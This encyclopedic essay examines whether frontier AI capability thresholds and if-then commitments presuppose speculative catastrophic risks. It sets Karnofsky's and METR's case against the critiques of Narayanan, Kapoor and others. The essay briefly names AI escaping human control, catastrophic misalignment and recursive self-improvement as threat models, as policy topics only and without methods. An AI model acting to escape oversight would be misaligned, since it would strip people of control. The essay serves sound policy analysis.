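# The objection that AI capability thresholds presuppose speculative catastrophic risks

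## What capability thresholds are and why their neutrality is disputed

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator judges that a model needs new safeguards. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have used such thresholds to decide how tightly to secure a model, whom to let use it and, at the extreme, whether to stop building it. Most of the thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or fully automated AI research. The companies publish them in policies usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which included capability thresholds in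 theirs.

Proponents offered capability thresholds as common ground for people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI will become. A threshold seems to let them postpone that disagreement by agreeing to act if a dangerous ability appears and to carry on if it never does. Critics answer that the disagreement has only moved to the choice of which abilities count as dangerous, a choice they say already assumes the catastrophes in dispute.

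### The if-then form

A capability threshold is the "if" part of a conditional promise, which Holden Karnofsky also calls a tripwire. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he states the promise as follows: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs more time to implement them. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR and was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

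His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Capability X is the ability to advise a person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise, so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. (He suggests in a note reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent.) The developer must ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model. It must also store the model's weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

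Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder than setting one. The ideal experiment would compare novices who have the model with a control group who have everything except the model, but nobody can run it with a real weapon. Testers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though these are slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common tests were far simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may be far from it too. Some developers therefore apply safeguards once tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, rather than waiting until it has clearly crossed it.

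### Thresholds on compute, risk and capability

A compute threshold is instead set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can measure that amount precisely and forecast it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. The early company frameworks that Karnofsky quotes used compute mainly to decide when to run tests. OpenAI planned to re-evaluate a model whenever its "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms, had more than doubled, and Anthropic planned to do so at every fourfold increase.

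A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. People ultimately care about expected harm, but it is the hardest of the three to work with because someone has to estimate probabilities for events that have mostly never happened.

Capability thresholds are a compromise. They describe something a model can do, which testers can at least look for, and nobody has to estimate a probability when the decision is made. But somebody still has to consider risk earlier, when choosing which capabilities to list. Karnofsky is unusually open about this process in his follow-up paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He lists a capability only if, unless demanding safeguards are in place, it poses a threat with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial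 likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. This is more or less a risk threshold, applied once, when the capabilities are chosen. Karnofsky and his collaborators worked through rough damage estimates for each threat, but he says none of this work had reached the stage of an in-depth public report.

### The neutrality argument

Proponents have claimed that thresholds suit everybody since thresholds were first introduced. METR, then called ARC Evals, first called its version a "responsible scaling policy". The original text, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, presented it as a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry. An edited version, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), instead claims "broad appeal" and argues that such policies are desirable under both high and low estimates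 of risk.

Karnofsky, who gives the reasoning most fully, imagines one person who expects the weapon-advising capability within a year or two and another who expects it in the distant future or never. The commitment binds a developer to costly safeguards only if the capability appears. The first person expects that to happen soon, and so expects the commitment to provide real protection. The second expects it to "amount to little beyond running evaluations". Both can sign as long as they agree that the capability would call for those safeguards if it appeared, even if they still disagree about when or whether it will.

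A little algebra helps to show what the argument needs. Let p be the probability that the capability appears, E the cost of testing for it, C the cost of the safeguards, and D the harm that the safeguards would prevent once the capability exists. With perfect tests, the commitment has an expected cost of E + pC and an expected benefit of pD, so it is worth having when

p(D − C) > E.

Two people whose values of p differ a hundredfold can both find this condition satisfied, provided that testing costs little and both think D is comfortably larger than C. If someone puts p at exactly 0, testing has a cost but no benefit, so they have no reason to sign. The neutrality applies to p but not to D, so someone who thinks the capability would do little harm even if it arrived also has no reason to sign, however small E is.

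Tests can also raise false alarms. If they do so with probability f, a doubter with p near zero should expect to pay about E + fC, and C may be very large. METR saw this and made its case conditional on evaluations being "sufficiently accurate". Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He argues that once a model does well on the hardest tests anyone can practically run, developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that the capability is there and act on it. This practice, called precautionary activation, is a defensible way to handle uncertainty, but the doubter may end up paying for safeguards because of a capability that nobody has shown to exist.

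### The critics and their three charges

Two overlapping groups raise this objection. The first holds the normal-technology view, named after the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They argue that its benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, that its effects will spread over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policy. The second group, the evidence-first critics, may have no settled view of AI's future. They argue that restrictions on AI should rest on demonstrated harm or on a measured increase in risk.

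People often call both groups optimists, a loose label that has some basis when it comes to catastrophic risks. In a slide deck also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said of society's preparedness, "We have work to do but we're on track." But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to bring the usual ills of technology in capitalist societies, including inequality. A review of their essay in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Some critics of the frameworks are not optimists at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk.

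The optimists' objection makes three charges. One is that the triggers presuppose catastrophic threat models, which are accounts of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI adds. Writing "if a model can advise a novice on a weapon" requires first picturing the novice, the weapon and the attack. Critics regard some of these accounts as speculative, meaning roughly that the true probability might be zero for all anyone knows. They have some scholarly support from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked substantiation. But the review was about the fear of AI slipping out of human control, so its finding bears much more on thresholds for autonomous AI than on thresholds for weapons advice.

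Another objection is that thresholds justify precaution against hypothetical harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, develops this objection. In their terms, an intervention is more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, burdens companies for what malicious users might do, and bypasses the normal processes of government. They accept that AI poses real misuse risks and that precaution is sometimes right, but they want a stronger justification for it, especially where society could invest in resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and recover. Evidence-first critics would also ask about marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what a search engine already offers. Both objections apply much more strongly to the response a threshold triggers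 (the "then") than to the threshold itself (the "if"). Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale and think that, done well, it could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly object to governments deciding which models may be released. Karnofsky replies that AI companies are not waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis before scaling up their systems, so they should not wait for one before committing to safeguards.

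The remaining charge is that thresholds entrench the leading developers' view of what counts as a risk, and proponents concede a good deal of it. Karnofsky wrote in late 2024 that most tripwires had come from company policies, which gave little explanation of how they were chosen. He drew up his own list after talking to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and outside specialists, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic. He hopes that tripwires will eventually rest on extensive public analysis, and he wants the general public to have a say because deciding which possible catastrophes justify costly safeguards requires a value judgement. He also says that if-then commitments work better for discrete catastrophes than for risks that build up over many small incidents, for which they are poorly suited. This explains why the lists are narrow,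 but it does little to reassure people who worry mostly about the small incidents and see policy being organised around the lists.

### Two senses of "presuppose"

Whether thresholds presuppose speculative catastrophes depends on what "presuppose" means. It may mean that a threshold's content comes from a threat model, or that anyone who adopts the threshold is committed to thinking the threat likely. People who raise the objection can easily shift between these two claims, but the evidence for each is very different.

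The content of the thresholds does come from threat models, as the companies themselves say. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how the company derives them. The company first identifies "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm". It then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for such a path to be open. If Google removed a path from its list, the threshold that depends on it would have no basis. Under this rule, an ability that leads only to lesser harms gets no Critical Capability Level, however well documented those harms are.

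Like Google, other AI companies use threat models to inform their capability thresholds, according to METR. A "plausible threat model" is also the first item on Karnofsky's list of criteria. The original ARC Evals text presented being "threat-model driven" as an advantage of the approach because it was meant to let people avoid arguing about likelihood.

Defining a threshold around a threat does not require believing that the threat is likely. Google's rule refers to "foreseeable" paths and to harm that "could" result, and neither word requires anyone to expect the harm. Similarly, a shipping line can fit lifeboats with a fairly detailed picture of a sinking in mind and still expect every ship to arrive.

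But "likely" covers two estimates. The first is how likely the capability is to appear, which is the p of the neutrality argument, and a signatory who doubts the risk may set it as low as they please. The second is how likely serious harm is once the capability exists. This is part of D, and the signatory does need a view on it. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this second likelihood for biological attacks. They point out that even with good information, an attacker still has to procure materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply know-how that is hard to write down, and that governments could make those steps harder now. Karnofsky agrees that the danger depends on such facts and says restrictions on DNA synthesis might remove it, but he thinks it may still be prudent to prepare for the world as it is. Elsewhere he reasons similarly about AI-assisted fraud, his example of a threat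 that can fall short of his damage criterion, because early incidents might push banks to improve their defences before the losses grew too large.

So a person can adopt a threshold without expecting AI to reach the capability, but they need some belief about what would happen if it did. The strength of belief required, and the evidence for it, may well differ between a threshold for weapons advice and one for AI that escapes human control.

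## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word "speculative" outright only to catastrophic misalignment, where misalignment means an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also covers accidents, arms races and misuse, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real.

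### An asteroid and a nuclear war

The definition depends on a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone diverted the asteroid, its course already determined whether it would hit. The 2 percent reflected astronomers' imprecise knowledge of that course, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call this uncertainty epistemic. An analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent is mostly expressing what they call stochastic uncertainty. The outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so observing the world more closely today is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

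A risk is speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through more observation or research. The asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative because the argument for it relies on assumptions about how people will build and deploy AI, and research could show whether those assumptions hold.

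A speculative risk, under this definition, can still be likely and deserve attention. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring its path again, and Narayanan seems to take a similar attitude to AI. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them.

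The definition also covers more than Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to. Research could determine whether an AI model improves a would-be attacker's chances, and might find that it doesn't. By this definition, the marginal risk from a model that gives weapons advice is speculative until someone measures it, even though the risk of a biological attack is not. The obvious response is to measure the marginal risk, which is the first step in an if-then commitment.

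### Why they distrust probabilities of catastrophe

Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough for the estimate to deserve any weight in public policy. They argue this most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events. A car insurer looks at past accidents among comparable drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For human extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from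 any of these how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes use a model instead. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out from these how frequency falls as size rises, and extend the curve to large impacts. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparably reliable model of either.

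That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and forecasting experts tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting expert gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was the best exercise of its kind so far.

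Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment about two forecasters to argue that track records can't practically show whom to trust on rare events. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never reports anything below 1 percent. If ε is that floor of 0.01 and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ only on a fraction ε of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score (which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) and ε² under the Brier score (the squared error). Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to order ε² or ε³. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts each, F stands out only if √(0.1/N) is much smaller than that advantage. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts with the logarithmic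 score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score.

These figures overstate the difficulty because they assume that F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical except on the rare ones, and most of the noise cancels. A similar calculation then gives N of order 10/ε², or roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under either score. The difference is therefore detectable, though only with many forecasts. The more serious problem is that someone with an excellent record on elections, or even on ordinary rare events, may have no special skill at forecasting an event unlike any of them.

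The essay also gives reasons why published estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons estimates might be too low, because advocates of restriction are the ones relying on high estimates and so bear the burden of evidence. But this principle only settles who has to justify their claims, and gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

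They also limit their complaint in two ways that matter for capability thresholds. First, they don't object to forecasting catastrophe as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find such forecasts helpful in their own decisions. Second, they think forecasting milestones in AI's abilities is feasible, provided the milestones are meaningful. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it gave policymakers very little information, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

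Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept estimates of p, the neutrality argument's term for the chance that a capability appears. Their critique applies to D, the expected harm once it has appeared. Karnofsky's criteria for listing a tripwire depend on judging how likely a catastrophe is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that judgements of this kind have no proper grounding.

### What a state may restrict

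Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that acts on a forecast owes the public an explanation for it, especially when the policy burdens some people more than others, as a ban on companies releasing AI models openly would. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". So they treat a licence requirement for AI developers differently from public funding for defences against AI, even if both would reduce the same risk. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because its justification convinced only people who already accepted its premises.

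The argument is about the use of state power, so the principle applies to a law that imposes a threshold on every developer, but not to a company that voluntarily adopts the same threshold and decides not to sell a model.

It is unclear how demanding the principle is. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, answered the 2025 essay at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group asks whether rules against discriminatory AI would satisfy the principle, given that people disagree about those too. The challenge is fair, because nearly all regulation rests on a belief that some reasonable person disputes. The principle therefore has to allow for degrees if it is to allow regulation at all. A law with a capability threshold would then do better than one based on someone's estimate of the odds of extinction,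 because opponents can inspect the test and argue about its result. They may still deny that the capability would lead to the harm.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They doubt that governments can enforce such policies, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also think the policies do harm. If many products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them. A society that relies on keeping capabilities scarce will be poorly prepared when someone steals or leaks a model's weights. And only researchers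 inside a few companies will have enough access to study the most advanced systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, an idea they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. Marchant and Stevens compare four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, and liability comes afterwards. Resilience comes partly before and partly after, since it means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. The measures in those three groups include protecting the press and other foundations of democracy, requiring transparency from developers, building early-warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. The fourth group, which includes promoting open models, will help if AI is a normal technology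 but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

An if-then commitment is neither of these things by definition, so anyone who uses the argument against company thresholds is making an inference. The strength of that inference depends on whether it concerns the "if" or the "then" of the commitment.

The safeguards fit Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of nonproliferation quite well. Karnofsky's requirement that a developer guard its weights against terrorist groups limits who can obtain the capability and rules out an open release. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe nonproliferation as a mindset that companies can adopt, such as by removing dual-use abilities from a model, preventing outside developers from retraining it, or relying on its training to decide which requests to refuse. They think that, with limited exceptions, such measures make society less resilient in the long run.

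Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that refusals can work very well in any case. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the person intends to do with the answer, which a model usually cannot determine. In Karnofsky's example, the safeguards must reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice. If no developer can achieve this, "deploy only with these safeguards" becomes "do not deploy" as soon as a model crosses the threshold, a much more demanding commitment than the doubter thought they were signing. Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw this conclusion themselves, but it follows fairly directly from what they say about refusals.

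The inference is weak for the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems and transparency requirements among the measures that everyone should support, and a company that tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results is doing something close to both.

### Why they expect compromise to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between two camps that disagree about AI is unlikely to work, because one camp's safeguard can increase the risk that the other camp fears. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear concentrated power more than superintelligence. Making open models widely available would reduce that danger, but if the other camp is right, it might also release something that nobody can control.

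The neutrality argument has no term for this effect. Let R be the extra risk that the safeguards themselves create. The condition for a worthwhile commitment, p(D − C) > E, then becomes

p(D − C − R) > E.

If R is larger than D − C, the left side is negative for every p above zero and becomes more negative as p rises. Someone who thinks this is true of a particular safeguard will refuse the commitment even if they expect the capability next month. Karnofsky's two signatories disagree about p, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the safety camp on nonproliferation is about whether D − C exceeds R.

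Narayanan and Kapoor make the point more broadly in a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. They write that people who mix the essay's worldview with that of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress, risk holding an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But they also write that agreement on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, and they were then working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what the two groups agreed on.

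R may often be smaller than they suggest. The AI Futures Project says that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and that most proposed safety laws have tried to exempt open projects. Rules that bind only the largest developers could reduce both concentrated power and the danger of losing control. But such exemptions might not last if open models reach the same thresholds a few months after closed ones.

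*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is a recent attempt at compromise from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It recommends that the American government specify thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies exceeded one, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Fist and colleagues require each preparatory measure to cost little, or to bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves unlikely, and they reject any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Those conditions answer two of Narayanan and Kapoor's main worries, and resilience is one of the paper's seven policy areas. But all 23 recommendations are preparations, and Fist and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of the slowdown that would follow a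 crossed threshold outweigh the downsides. The two camps can apparently agree on the tests and the preparations, but they disagree about what to do once a threshold is crossed.

### The reply to Derek Thompson

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's effect on jobs but not of its dangers. He thought AI's emergent abilities, which surprise even its developers, made it abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from releasing products. In their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede an important difference between the two. Slow adoption by businesses delays AI's effect on jobs, but attackers do not have to wait for any organisation to adopt it. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on the balance between attackers and defenders, which governments can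 influence by investing in resilience.

Most of the reply is about the burdens of extraordinary action. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI, and they think restrictions can gain at most a few months before open models catch up. To gain more time, a government would need to license models and restrict what researchers may publish. They recall that the American government once tried to control encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

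Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it is precautionary, it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They wrote these marks for government action, so applying them to a company's own policy is an inference. The comparison below applies them to a voluntary company threshold and to a law that bars all developers from deploying a model past the threshold until certain safeguards are in place.

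Both are precautionary because the harm is only anticipated, even if tests demonstrate that a model has a capability. Under precautionary activation, the capability is unproven too. Narayanan and Kapoor add that precaution is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative would address the same risk. This point counts mainly against the law, because a legislature could require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA instead of restricting AI models. A company deciding about its own model cannot impose screening on anyone else.

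The law closely fits the description of the burden when the threshold concerns misuse, because it would burden developers for what criminals might do. A company that adopts a threshold voluntarily has accepted its own share of the burden, but its customers haven't agreed to theirs. A biologist whose legitimate questions go unanswered loses out whether the threshold is voluntary or required by law. Thresholds for AI that acts on its own are different because there may be no criminal involved. The developer built the system that would do the damage, so it is hard to call the developer a bystander.

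The law can do better on bypassing normal government than on any other mark. Narayanan and Kapoor have emergency declarations and executive orders in mind. A statute goes through the normal process, because a legislature debates it and courts can review it, but an agency that created the same threshold by decree would bypass that process. A voluntary threshold uses no government authority, so strictly speaking the mark does not apply. But the underlying worry is accountability to the public, and there a voluntary threshold looks worse, because a company decides which catastrophes matter without asking anyone outside.

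So the law has two of the marks when it concerns misuse, and the voluntary threshold has one clearly and another in part. A law that only required developers to test their models and publish the results would rank very low, since it would restrict almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise place voluntary testing low on their scale, even though a rumoured executive order was to introduce it and they list executive orders as an example of unilateral authority. They seem to care much more about whether a measure restricts people than about which part of government it came from.

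They also challenge supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, because otherwise demands will grow as AI improves. A clearly written if-then commitment partly meets this challenge by stating in advance what will trigger which safeguards. However, it sets no upper limit on those safeguards, and whoever wrote it can add more later.

### Whether "speculative" is a reason to wait

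The AI Futures Project reads the 2025 essay as advice to policymakers not to focus on speculative risks, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend this. It replies that the category of speculative risk is incoherent, and that neglecting such risks would be a mistake even if the category were coherent.

The charge of incoherence starts from how much forecasters disagree about nuclear war, which is supposed to be the non-speculative case. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the future would assign a probability of 0 or 100 percent to nuclear war, and would do the same for an AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project concludes that AI is a harder case of the same problem.

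The difference is one of degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor's two kinds of probability are harder to separate than they suggest. But disagreeing about the size of a risk is different from doubting that it exists. People who say 16 percent and people who say 40 percent all know that nuclear weapons work and that the United States has used them in war. With catastrophic misalignment, we don't yet know whether the feared process would happen at all in the systems that people build. This distinction is useful, though it is less tidy than the essay's and can change with new evidence.

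The AI Futures Project makes a better point when it argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent. They worry a great deal about systemic harms such as the erosion of social trust, but nobody has a precise model of that either, and AI might conceivably improve trust. If the lack of a precise model is a reason for caution about catastrophic risks, it should also be a reason for caution about systemic ones.

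The AI Futures Project's main example of neglect is Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps of thinking about the new virus. One saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and extrapolated to a pandemic. The other thought that very bad outcomes are usually unlikely and that the extrapolation needed too many unproven assumptions. The first camp was right, and the AI Futures Project compares the second to people who set aside speculative risks. It expects the objection that it has picked one alarm that came true over others that did not, such as the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. It answers that people should use their best judgement, and that great uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if they were certain of safety.

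That principle is sound, but the Covid example supports less than it seems to. People who took the virus seriously could watch case counts grow from day to day. Capability tests similarly measure AI's abilities, but not the harm those abilities might cause. Covid is therefore a good argument for testing and for deciding beforehand how to respond to a bad result, but a weaker one for restrictions based on a forecast alone. The charge of neglect also does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor well, since they want research, monitoring and resilience whatever the risk turns out to be. In their September 2025 guide, they said the reply mostly did not address their argument, and they declined to answer it point by point.

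Timing is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Measuring first works only if the answer comes early enough to act on. With YR4, astronomers had almost eight years between the first alarming estimate and the possible impact, which was enough time to look again. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the difficulty at the start of their 2024 essay, writing that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late".

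A 2026 essay from Planned Obsolescence takes this problem seriously but keeps Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of evidence, although its author is much more worried about AI than they are. The author compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because strict rules work better over time, and warns that looser rules for policymaking would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation. But strict rules are slow. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and a scientific consensus took perhaps another eighty years. The author fears that there will be far less time to reach agreement about AI, and hopes that researchers can establish the facts much faster.

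### A conditional stance of their own

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know that AI will remain a normal technology. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend open models and other measures that could backfire if AI became superintelligent, but only "cautiously" and "for now". They also want policymakers to be better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

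They have since been more specific about what might change their view. The September 2025 guide describes plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents cross "capability thresholds for transformative real-world impacts". They think crossing such thresholds is necessary for those impacts but not always sufficient. In a note, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it.

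The condition became more prominent in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One of STABL's first aims is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of AI's effects. They still say that resilience must become central and still expect highly capable models to be widely available.

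This has the same structure as the first half of an if-then commitment. They name a capability that would change their view and are building tests for it, but they don't say what anyone should do if the tests come back positive. One reason to leave that open is that a response chosen years in advance might not fit the circumstances. But in their reply to Thompson, they also describe an American government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its own agencies. Such a government may need to agree on its response before the tests come back positive.

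## How much evidence a restriction needs

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the more extraordinary a restriction is, the stronger its justification must be, but they don't specify how strong. Evidence-first critics have tried to set a standard by asking for evidence of marginal risk, and the most demanding want it before governments write any new rules for AI.

### How to assess marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, adapted from how security specialists analyse threats to computers. The paper is about open-weight models, which the American government was then considering whether to restrict. Spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends an email written to deceive one particular person, illustrates the six steps.

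1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, who would commit it, how, and with what resources. A lone scammer works differently from a government's hackers.
2. Describe the existing risk. People already send deceptive emails without AI, so the analyst needs to know how much of this goes on.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email providers and operating systems already filter out many of these messages.
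4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the filters work equally well on emails written by people and by AI, a model that writes them adds little. The analyst can also compare an open model with a closed one, but then has to check how well the closed model's safeguards really work.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defences improve too, sometimes with the help of AI.
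6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for instance, identified a threat but didn't assess the existing risk or provide evidence that open models increased it. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk. So evidence was lacking in early 2024 partly because few studies had been designed to find it.

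They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for this for years, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with little skill make them of a chosen person on a laptop or even a phone, and this had already done clear harm.

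The method can therefore justify action, and Kapoor and colleagues call for a crackdown on models tailored to make such images. But this harm builds up over many separate incidents, and Karnofsky says if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms of that kind. A regulator who followed the evidence in 2024 would have started with a problem that catastrophe thresholds don't cover.

Kapoor and colleagues stated that their finding about security flaws assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, that assumption looked less safe. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They reported that an AI agent in one competition had found 77 percent of the flaws in real software, and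 that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI in their operations. They considered it still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover risks nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they also set aside AI takeover as speculative. For AI takeover, comparing a model with existing tools would be simple, because a search engine can't escape anyone's control, but it would be hard to find any evidence at all.

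### Two standards of proof

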